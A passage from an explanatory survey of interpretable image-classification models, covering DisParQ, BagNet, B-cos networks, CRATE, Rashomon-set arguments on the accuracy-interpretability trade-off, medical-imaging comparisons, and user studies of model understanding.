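On ImageNet, a classifier using the reconstructed summary scored 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for one using DINOv2's summary directly. On CUB-200 the figures were 89.4% and 90.4%. The largest gap on any dataset was 2.2 points, on car models. The fairest comparison is with the same backbone on its own, and the bottleneck reduces accuracy very little relative to that.

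Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, but they are harder to interpret than the parts. Each attribute consists of 16 choices from 64 options, or 96 bits, so a single part can have vastly more codes than there are bird species. Pardyl and colleagues found that the codes for one part tend to group by class. For example, the four beaks with codes most like that of an evening grosbeak's beak all belonged to evening grosbeaks. They see this as a sensible division, in which the concept identifies the part and the attribute identifies its type. But a region labelled "beak" may then also convey the species, much as a leaking concept does.

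The concepts don't come with names either. Pardyl and colleagues tried to name them automatically from a vocabulary of about 102,000 words and phrases. When they checked the names against human part labels, the best method led back to the right part only 32% of the time. Users have to work out what a concept means from example patches, as they do with PIP-Net.

To explain an answer, the researchers delete one part from the description, run the decoder again and measure how far the score for the chosen class falls. For a blue jay, the head and one wing accounted for 81% of the total fall across all the parts that supported the answer. This is good evidence that those parts mattered, but it comes from an experiment on the model. The transformer in step 5 combines all the parts in ways that people can't easily follow, so nobody can work out the answer directly from the parts, as they can with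 ProtoPNet's weighted sum. Deleting one part at a time can also miss redundancy, as Kim and Canny's filter could with the two lane markings.

### Can people predict what the model will match?

Pardyl and colleagues also tested whether 120 participants could understand the concepts used by DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, which names its concepts from a text vocabulary. Participants saw example patches for one concept beside a new image with four marked regions, and were asked to choose the region that the model had matched to the concept. They could also answer "none of the above", so guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

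| Model | All images | Birds | Cars | Mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 65% | 73% | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| CFM | 52% | 50% | 57% | 49% |

DisParQ did best overall, though its lead over PIP-Net on birds was not statistically significant. Participants also rated its concepts as more consistent than those of PIP-Net and CFM, overall and on birds. On cars, its lead in consistency ratings was statistically significant only over CFM, and on the mixed objects all three had similarly low ratings.

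These results are better evidence than a survey of whether explanations sound convincing, because each question had a right answer that depended on what the model did. Still, participants chose the wrong region almost a third of the time. The task also covered only part of the model's reasoning, since participants predicted where the model would find a part but not which class it would choose or whether it would be wrong.

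A DisParQ description shows which regions the system has grouped together and lets people find similar regions in other images, but it doesn't show why DINOv2 gave those regions similar features. DINOv2 is a transformer, so the features for a region marked as a beak may depend partly on the wings, or on the branch the bird is on. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that even concepts that look coherent may depend on misleading patterns in the backbone's training data.

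## Can every layer be made readable, and not only the last step?

Like the concept and prototype networks, DisParQ leaves its backbone opaque. A few designs change the backbone by restricting how much of the image each feature can depend on, how a layer combines its inputs, or what a layer is meant to achieve.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, limited the area of the image that each feature is computed from. Their network, BagNet, is a modified version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Some of ResNet-50's filters combine neighbouring positions, and each layer of such filters enlarges the area that a feature depends on. BagNet replaces many of these filters with ones that cover a single position, so each final feature depends on a square patch 9,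 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to the version.

BagNet classifies an image in three steps.

1. It turns each patch into 2,048 features.
2. A weighted sum of those features gives the patch a score for each class.
3. It averages each class's scores over all the patches, and the class with the highest average is the answer.

Anyone can therefore work out exactly how much each patch added to the score for "deer", and that amount can't include information from elsewhere in the image. This avoids the problem with ProtoPNet's boxes and the overlapping cells in Kim and Canny's driving network, which did include such information.

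Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. BagNet reached 87.6% on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, scored 90.1%.

The patches with the highest scores can show that BagNet is relying on the wrong part of a picture. It often recognises a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. It mistook a picture of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture included sliced cucumber, whose edges look like apple when seen alone. An engineer can find such faults by looking at the patches, without a post-hoc method.

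BagNet's drawback is that it ignores how the parts of an image fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. This would be a serious defect in a self-driving car, which has to detect whether a cyclist is to its left or its right. It matters less on ImageNet, where ordinary networks may not rely much on arrangement either. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images to destroy the overall shapes but keep the local textures, VGG-16 still scored 79.4%.

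In BagNet, people can see how the evidence from each patch adds up, but a deep network still calculates each patch's score. People can see that a patch with fingers in it has a high score for "tench", but they have to guess that the fingers caused it.

### Weights that have to match the input

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changes the arithmetic in every layer. The weighted sum in an ordinary unit equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An ordinary unit can therefore give a large output even when the inputs match its weights poorly, if those weights are large.

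A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power, B:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign of cos(x, w)

Here x is the input, ‖x‖ is its length and w is the list of weights. Suppose w is (1, 0). The inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, and their cosines with w are 0.6 and 1. With B = 1, which gives an ordinary weighted sum, the outputs are 3 and 5. With B = 2, they are 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 and 5 × 1² = 5.

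The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. Because the weights cannot be made longer, training has to raise the score for the right class by turning them towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

The same formula lets people collapse the whole network into one step. A B-cos unit is a weighted sum whose weights shrink when the match is poor:

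scaled weights = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ × w

For the input (3, 4), the scaled weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 gives 1.8 again. Once the image is fixed, every cosine in the network is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x) times the image.

A small two-layer example shows this. With a second unit added, with weights (0, 1), the first layer turns (3, 4) into (1.8, 3.2). A final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) turns those two numbers into 3.61. The combined matrix has entries 0.357 and 0.635, and 0.357 × 3 + 0.635 × 4 is also 3.61. The first input contributed 1.07 and the second 2.54.

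For a photograph, the same calculation gives each pixel's contribution to a class, and these contributions add up to the class's score. They add up only if the layers have no biases, the constants that ordinary layers add to their sums, because biases don't come from any pixel. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that in some small networks trained with biases, the biases made up most of the difference between the scores of the two leading classes.

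As Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *B-cosification*, a paper on converting finished networks, many ordinary networks also reduce exactly to a matrix plus a constant for any one image. But people usually can't make sense of that matrix. In a B-cos network the weights have had to match the input, so when Böhle and colleagues display a row of W(x) as a coloured picture, it looks like the object, which is the real advance over a plain gradient map.

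### Accuracy when trained from scratch

The figures below are ImageNet accuracies from Böhle and colleagues. A vision transformer is a transformer that takes image patches as input, and ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 82.5% | 77.5% |
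| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Large vision transformer | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Medium vision transformer with four convolutional layers first | 76.8% | 77.1% |

With standard training, B-cos versions of older convolutional networks scored at most 2 points below the ordinary versions. The gap was much larger for ConvNeXt and the small transformers. Böhle and colleagues attribute the ConvNeXt gap to a training recipe that other researchers had carefully tuned for the ordinary version. They may be right, but they didn't test this by tuning a recipe for B-cos.

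On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the explanations highlighted the objects more clearly.

### Scoring the explanations

To compare explanations, Böhle and colleagues used a test called the grid pointing game. They pasted nine photographs of different classes into a 3-by-3 grid and generated an explanation of each class's score. An explanation of the "dog" score did well if most of its positive evidence fell on the photograph of the dog. Evidence spread evenly over the grid would put 11% there.

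The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients as the image changes from blank to complete, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers tested transformers on 2-by-2 grids, where an even spread scores 25%. The B-cos version of a medium-sized transformer scored 74.6%. A method that combines the attention maps from all layers scored 25%, because it produces the same map for every class.

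These differences are large, but the pointing game measures whether a map highlights the right place. It uses only photographs that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence. A faithful map can also lose points, if the network really does find a little evidence for "dog" in a neighbouring photograph and the map shows it. Grad-CAM scored well too, although it explains only a fraction of the network. The argument that B-cos maps are faithful therefore depends on the arithmetic, and the pointing game mostly shows that their evidence falls on the right object.

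### What an exact summary leaves out

The toy unit with weights (1, 0) shows one limit of the summary. For the input (3, 4), the second number contributes zero to the output of 1.8. But changing the 4 to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input (3, 0) matches the weights perfectly. The second number had lowered the output by worsening the match, but the summary takes the quality of the match as fixed, so it doesn't show this effect. Likewise, a pixel in a photograph may affect the answer even if its contribution is zero. The map shows exactly how the score adds up for this image, but predicting the score for a changed image requires running the network again.

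The summary also holds for only one image, because a B-cos network has a new matrix for every photograph. The loan rule uses the same point system for every applicant, so a person who has read it knows how it will treat the next one. A viewer might infer from a thousand maps that the network recognises blackbirds by a red shoulder patch, but that rule is not part of the calculation and may not hold for the next blackbird.

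A complete and faithful map can still be hard to interpret. Böhle and colleagues found that some B-cos networks gave every class a lot of positive evidence from the edges of the image, then used features of the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The maps correctly showed bright edges on every photograph, so a viewer would learn almost nothing from them about why the network had chosen one class over another. The researchers solved this by changing the training targets so that the positive evidence would come from the object itself.

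For vision transformers, the summary isn't quite complete, because these networks add numbers to each patch to mark its position, and those numbers affect the score without belonging to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues found that the maps were still good, and left designing a transformer without these numbers to future work.

The same arithmetic can explain any unit inside the network, which partly shows what the network has learned. Böhle and colleagues (2022) found units that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in different colours, sizes and poses. Several others responded to watermarks, which could let a network identify a class without recognising the object if only some classes' images carry them. But people supplied the names for what the units responded to by looking at examples, as they do with prototypes.

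### B-cos beyond photographs

Later work has tried to add concepts to the pixel maps. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *Discover-then-Name* uses to find concepts without labels. It aims to explain an output through concepts and to trace those concepts faithfully through the network. The concepts add meaning that a pixel map lacks, but someone still has to decide what each one stands for.

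*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the method to networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Each prediction divides exactly into contributions from each feature of each atom, and the researchers report small losses of accuracy. Such graphs may suit B-cos better than photographs do, because a feature like "this atom is chlorine" is meaningful on its own, unlike the value of a single pixel.

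Image generators are a harder case. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word of a prompt contributed to the picture. "Penguin" contributed 17.1% on average. When the generator failed to draw a shark, the word "shark" had contributed only 0.18%. This failure was easy to catch because the training data focused on five subjects, and sharks were not among them. The pictures were only 64 pixels wide and worse than an ordinary generator's. The word contributions also didn't fully explain the picture, because a generator runs its network many times and the steps in between add their own biases.

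### CRATE, a transformer derived from an objective

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, began with a mathematical statement of what good features are and derived the layers of a network from it. Their network is called CRATE. Like other vision transformers, it cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The tokens, Z, should make this quantity as large as possible:

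R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) estimates how many bits it would take to store all the tokens to a given precision, so it is large when the tokens are varied. Rᶜ(Z; U) estimates the bits needed after projecting the tokens onto U, a set of spaces with only a few dimensions each, so it is small when the tokens are compact within those spaces. The last term counts the nonzero numbers in Z, and λ sets how much that count matters. On this view, good tokens form distinct, compact groups and use few nonzero numbers.

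Each layer of CRATE is meant to improve this quantity a little, in two steps.

1. *Compression.* The layer changes the tokens in the direction that should reduce Rᶜ. After some approximations, the formula for this step looks like an attention layer in which one matrix does the work of three.
2. *Sparsification.* The layer rewrites the tokens as combinations of patterns from a learned dictionary and sets small values to zero. This replaces the small ordinary network that follows attention in a standard transformer.

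The derivation determines the form of each layer, but ordinary training on labelled images sets the spaces and the dictionary, separately for every layer. In a longer paper from the same year, Yu and colleagues call a network white-box if people understand the motivation and structure of each layer. That is a much weaker property than being able to tell from the computation why the network gave an output. An engineer who inspects CRATE's seventh layer knows what it is supposed to do to the tokens, but can't say what its dictionary patterns represent or why the network labelled a photograph "Samoyed".

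An early version of CRATE with about 23 million weights scored 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for a vision transformer of similar size. Enlarging it to 78 million weights raised the score only to 71.3%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the sparsification step was too small. They gave it a larger dictionary, a separate dictionary for turning the result back into tokens, and a shortcut that carries the input around the step. In a like-for-like comparison, these changes raised accuracy from 68.5% to about 76.5%. With smaller patches and pretraining on a bigger version of ImageNet, the new network reached 83.2%, and a larger one reached 85.1%.

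So CRATE can be accurate, but the changes also bring the step closer to the ordinary network it replaced. Yang and colleagues maintain that the mathematics remains interpretable, and they report that larger versions separate objects from their backgrounds better without being trained to. That is evidence that the features follow the outlines of objects, but it doesn't show what the features mean or how they lead to an answer.

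### Whether the compression step compresses

Even the purpose of CRATE's layers is disputed. Yu and colleagues found that compression and sparsity on ImageNet both improved from layer to layer in most cases, and more so after training. A textbook on this approach, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), likewise describes every layer as consistently lowering both measures.

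Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms of numbers that are at least 1, and compressing the tokens means bringing those numbers down. For a number v close to 1,

log v ≈ (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)²

The derivation of the attention step uses only the second part, −½(v − 1)². But this term gets smaller as v gets larger, so a step that reduces it increases v and spreads the tokens out. Hu and colleagues tested this with 12 attention-only layers and random input, and found that Rᶜ rose at every layer.

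They then tested complete networks on two sets of small images. Before training, the full objective improved through the first nine layers and worsened after that. As training went on, it got worse at nearly every layer. They suspect that the sparsification step does some of the compressing. These results don't directly contradict Yu and colleagues, who used a larger dataset and measured two parts of the objective but not R(Z). Still, a network can classify images well even when one of its steps does the opposite of what it was derived to do, so the derivation alone is poor evidence of what a layer does.

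The version of CRATE that Yu and colleagues trained also departs from the theory by replacing one of the derived matrices with a freely learned one. Hu and colleagues write that this improves accuracy but "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability". They still found the objective useful in other ways, since it correlated with how well different versions of the network performed on new images, and adding it to the training loss improved accuracy.

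Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* uses a related objective to derive a form of attention that needs less computation. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* addresses a mismatch in CRATE. CRATE's layers are designed to make tokens compact, but the network is trained to predict correct labels. The paper derives a network made only of attention layers and trains it without labels, so that the training goal fits the layers' purpose. A better fit would give engineers more reason to trust the stated purpose of each layer, but they would still have to find out what the layer's features represent.

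## Must a readable model be less accurate?

Restricting a network to make it more readable sometimes barely reduces its accuracy and sometimes reduces it a lot. On ImageNet, a B-cos ResNet-50 nearly matched the ordinary version, but the smallest B-cos vision transformer lost ten points. Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate rests partly on a mathematical argument. Semenova, Rudin and Parr worked out conditions under which simple models about as accurate as complex ones must exist, in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019).

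### The argument from many good models

Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set as every model in a given class whose error on the training data is close to the lowest:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

The small number θ sets how close the model must be. The argument then has four steps.

1. On many datasets the Rashomon set is large, so many different models fit about equally well.
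2. Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give similar outputs.
3. Similar outputs produce similar errors, so a simple model that is close enough to a good complex one is also good.
4. A large Rashomon set therefore contains simple models that are about as accurate as the best complex one.

The researchers proved a version of the conclusion that takes steps 2 and 3 as assumptions. They also give an example of why the size of the set matters. If 1% of 100,000 possible models are good, picking 526 at random gives a better than 99% chance of getting at least one good one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 picks to have a better than 99% chance. Simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, and the researchers call the example artificial.

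The size of a Rashomon set is usually hard to measure, so the researchers suggest an indirect check. If several standard methods do about equally well on a dataset, the set may be large, and it makes sense to look for a readable model in it. They also allowed decision trees to grow deeper or polynomials to become more complicated on 52 datasets from a public repository. On all of them, the error fell at first and then levelled off, after which the share of good models shrank.

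Later work attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the data. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet one defaults and the other repays. No model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records, so a complicated model gains little from its extra detail and may only fit accidents of the training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise pushes people towards simpler classes of model, where a larger share of models perform well. On 19 datasets, that share fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

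### Why the argument is weaker for pixels

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems with little noise, among which she includes computer vision. The right label for a photograph of a chair, for example, does not depend on chance. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, likewise aim their proposals particularly at noisy data in tables.

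Unlike a clear photograph of a chair, a mammogram may not contain enough information to settle whether a mass is malignant, and radiologists often disagree. Readable models may therefore have a better chance of matching the accuracy of opaque ones on some medical images than on ImageNet.

The assumption that every good complex model has a simple one nearby is even more doubtful when the simple model must work directly on pixels. A short rule about pixel values can't come close to matching a good network's outputs, because it fails when an object moves within the image. The assumption is more plausible for short rules about a backbone's features, but then the argument covers only the last layer. Donnelly and colleagues restricted their work in this way when they computed the first Rashomon set for computer vision.

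The proof also uses "simple" in a technical sense, to describe a small or inflexible class of functions rather than functions people can understand. A weighted sum of five unnamed features is simple in this sense, but a radiologist couldn't tell from it why a network had flagged a scan. An accurate, readable vision model may still exist, but the Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect one, so the evidence has to come from models people have built.

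### The Standard Interpretable Model

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) give a different argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They start from three requirements. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the output must depend only on the concepts, and the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

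They acknowledge that a model that meets all three will often lose information:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Y is the right answer, Ŷ the model's answer, C the concepts and Z the input. I is how much one quantity reveals about another, as in the measure of leakage. Concepts computed from an image can't reveal more about the right answer than the image does, and they usually reveal less.

Their remedy is to add an opaque part, called a residual, that works from the full input:

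output = F(concepts) + r(input)

F, the readable part, trains as if r did not exist, and r learns to correct F's errors. Switching r off therefore leaves exactly the readable model that training without r would have produced. The researchers also want a change to a concept to shift the full output by the same amount as it shifts F.

This protects the readable part, but it doesn't make the whole model readable. Suppose F gives "apple" a score of 1.2 because the object is round and small, and r subtracts 2.0 because of its texture. The total is −0.8, so the model rejects "apple". A user can read exactly why F gave "apple" a positive score, but that score didn't determine the answer. The full model also breaks the second requirement, because texture affected the output and is not one of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had made a similar trade-off when he added unnamed units to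 a bird classifier.

Barbiero and colleagues tested accuracy with small language models trained on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word piece better. A model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding the residual, the part that people can't read, closed most of the gap, although the researchers claim a match in their abstract. Perplexity returned to roughly the concept-only level when the residual was switched off, so most of the improvement came from the residual. These experiments support the claim that an accurate model can contain an undamaged readable part, but not the stronger claim that this part can be as accurate as a black box. They also didn't compare accuracy on images.

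An image experiment in the same paper tested whether models' use of "red" matches people's. The researchers made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and used three vision-language models, including CLIP, to rank them by redness. All three got many comparisons wrong. For Moondream2, one of the three, the researchers then matched each test image to the nearest of a series of examples already sorted by redness, which gave a perfect ranking. The model's features therefore contained the information needed to rank the images, even though its answers were often wrong. When concept bottlenecks get their labels from such models, bad labels may account for some of the accuracy they lose.

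### Breast masses

Medical images allow a more direct test, because researchers have trained readable and opaque networks on the same scans. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms, using 1,136 images from 484 patients. The network compares the edge of a breast mass with prototypes of different margins, such as spiculated margins, whose outward spikes are a typical sign of cancer. It scores each type of margin and uses the scores to predict whether the mass is malignant.

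The researchers first tried an ordinary ProtoPNet. It had high accuracy on validation images but matched medically irrelevant regions, a fault they could not have seen from the accuracy figure alone. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of 30 images, and the researchers penalised prototypes during training for responding anywhere else.

The final network classified margins as accurately as a black box trained on the same data. For malignancy, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the black-box VGG-16 and an estimated 0.91 for radiologists. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The test set had only 75 images, too few to tell whether the 0.03 gap between the two models is real.

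A doctor can read which margin prototypes a mass resembles and how the margin affects the prediction, but the VGG-16 backbone that computes the resemblance is still opaque. The network also starts from a region of the mammogram that already contains a mass, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it can find one.

### Small lesions in the retina

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a BagNet that uses 33-pixel patches to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A training penalty pushes most patch scores towards zero, so the evidence comes from a few places that a doctor can check, but how the model scores each patch is still opaque.

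BagNet classified 90.6% of 6,956 test images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 91.4% correctly. The paper calls the two comparable, but accuracy understates the difference because nearly three quarters of the images were healthy. BagNet's AUC was 0.904 and ResNet-50's was 0.935, a gap too large to be due to chance. BagNet missed about 100 more of the 1,838 diseased images but raised about 50 fewer false alarms. On ten datasets from other sources, ResNet-50 had the higher AUC on six and BagNet on four.

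In return, BagNet's evidence was easy to verify. Ophthalmologists had marked a lesion in 94.1% of the regions it highlighted, compared with 65.6% of those highlighted by Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-50. Guided Backpropagation is a weak baseline, since it had failed the saliency sanity checks.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, then graded images with and without the network's help. This was a retrospective study on stored images, not a trial with patients.

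| Help given | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and highlighted regions | 78.6% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which a black box could also have made. The highlighted regions mainly saved time. The researchers chose images so that the network would be right on exactly 75% of them, and the doctors with full help did only slightly better than the network alone.

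Djoumessi and colleagues say the network loses little accuracy because early retinopathy causes tiny, scattered lesions that fit inside a patch. They warn that the explanations may be poor for advanced disease, where lesions can cover much of the retina.

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) also supports this. It compares several networks on grading retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, another eye disease, whose lesions are often larger.

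| Network | Retinopathy, 5 grades | Macular degeneration, 6 grades |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| Vision transformer | 81.1% | 76.3% |
| Swin, a newer transformer | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| BagNet | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| BagNet with attention and sparse evidence | 85.3% | 77.3% |

BagNet matched ResNet-50 on retinopathy but lost almost four points on macular degeneration. Adding attention layers, which let patches exchange information, recovered most of that loss but made the network less readable, because the evidence shown at one spot can now depend on other parts of the retina. How much accuracy a model loses under a restriction therefore depends heavily on whether the task needs the information that the restriction removes.

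### A readable layer that changes almost nothing

*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) presents a way to make standard networks "inherently interpretable" by changing only their last layers. ResNet-50 normally averages each feature over the image and then computes a weighted sum for each class. SoftCAM computes the weighted sum at every location first, which gives a map of evidence for each class, and then averages each map. These are the accuracies on three tasks.

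| Task | VGG-16 | With SoftCAM | ResNet-50 | With SoftCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, photographs | 90.7% | 91.5% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Retinal deposits, cross-section scans | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Pneumonia, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

For ResNet-50, the result was close to guaranteed, because the two versions can compute exactly the same outputs. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in one place and 4 in another, and a weight of 3. Averaging first gives 3 × 3 = 9. Weighting first gives 6 and 12, which also average to 9. The small differences in the table must therefore come from training. The change to VGG-16 is more substantial, because its last layers do more than a weighted sum.

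With an optional penalty that removes weak evidence from the maps, accuracy stayed within about a point of the original. This result is more meaningful because the penalty does restrict the network. But the backbone is as opaque as before. In the hybrid retina study, each cell of ResNet-50's final grid could draw on a window 427 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide image, so the evidence in a bright cell may come from almost anywhere in the image.

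### Chest X-rays with B-cos networks

B-cos networks restrict every layer, so they are a better test. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained them to detect pneumonia. The B-cos versions of a large ConvNeXt were about two points less accurate than the ordinary network. But they detected about 80% of the pneumonia cases, compared with 45% for the ordinary network, and had an AUC of 0.88 rather than 0.82.

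A network can catch more cases by lowering its threshold for flagging a patient, but this would also lower its accuracy on healthy patients. AUC doesn't depend on that threshold, so the rise in AUC is better evidence of a real improvement. It is less clear that readability caused the improvement, because the ordinary ConvNeXt may have trained badly on this task.

The maps also had a grid pattern that covered the lungs. The pattern faithfully reflected how the network skips pixels when it shrinks an image, but it made the maps useless to a doctor. Arya and colleagues replaced the skipping with two kinds of smoothing, and the grid disappeared. On a second collection of X-rays, with 14 kinds of abnormality, the original B-cos network detected 44.8% of the findings. One kind of smoothing reduced this to 40.7% and the other to 31.5%, which was below the ordinary network's 39.0%. Making a faithful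 network's maps easier to read can therefore reduce its accuracy.

### What the accuracy comparisons leave out

The pneumonia results also show how much accuracy depends on the choice of images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 95.3% in Berens's study and 83.5% in the B-cos study, though both used the same public collection. Berens kept 14,863 of the 30,227 images and left out X-rays that were abnormal but showed no pneumonia, which are probably the hardest to tell from pneumonia. On an easy test, both kinds of network can score so well that a real difference between them is hard to see.

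Another weakness is that the black boxes used for comparison, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, are about ten years old. Matching them doesn't show that a readable network can match the best one available. On ImageNet, the B-cos restriction reduced accuracy far more for the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny than for ResNet-50. But newer networks aren't always more accurate on small medical datasets. In the retina study, neither of the two transformers beat ResNet-50. A fair comparison would use whichever black box does best on the dataset in question and put equal effort into tuning both models.

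Some readable models also start from prepared inputs that a finished product would have to produce itself. The mammography network starts from a region containing a mass, ProtoPNet's bird photographs were cropped to the bird, and CW-Net's planner gets a list of objects from an opaque perception system. If another network has to do this work, the comparison should include that network's errors and opacity too.

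Most of the comparisons concern classification, where the network gives one answer for a whole image. Detection, which locates each object, and segmentation, which outlines it, require much more. BagNet, for example, classifies an image without using the positions of its patches, but a detector has to report where each object is. Berens lists both tasks as future work for SoftCAM. The driving studies offer some evidence for video, but Kim and Canny tested their attention network only on recordings.

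The gap is widest for general-purpose vision-language models, which answer open-ended questions about almost any image. Barbiero and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as the largest concept-based model available, and it works only with text. It has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and another 101,000 learned without them. When the researchers left the unlabelled concepts out of their analysis, the model's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled ones, still far too many for a person to check for every word. When they limited the model to 16 active concepts at a time, few enough for a person to inspect, its predictions got worse.

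## Do people understand models that are built to be readable?

A person can inspect 16 active concepts but may not bother to, or may draw the wrong conclusion from them, so a model that is readable in principle can still mislead its users. To find out whether people understand a model, researchers need to give them tasks they can get wrong, such as predicting what a car will do (as in the CW-Net studies) or which region a model will match (as in the study by Pardyl and colleagues).

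### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

One warning comes from a study of tabular data, where models are easiest to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The simplest model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, some participants had a model that used eight facts about the apartment instead of two. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

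Participants who saw the two-part formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict for a new apartment, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who had a black box that used eight facts, even though following the predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate.

In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting a serious mistake. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see this in the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

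The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth experiment, the difference returned, except among participants who saw a red message about the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The formula did help the researchers find the fault, since they designed the odd apartment after noticing how much the model valued bathrooms. They were looking for weaknesses in the model, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor than to someone who consults it case by case. The experiments tested only one kind of model, with paid laypeople as participants, and the results may not carry over to images.

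### Explanations for wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on images, with 950 participants in 19 small studies. They compared Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, with three networks designed to be readable (BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). For the main tests, they used bird photos from CUB-200 and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

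In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

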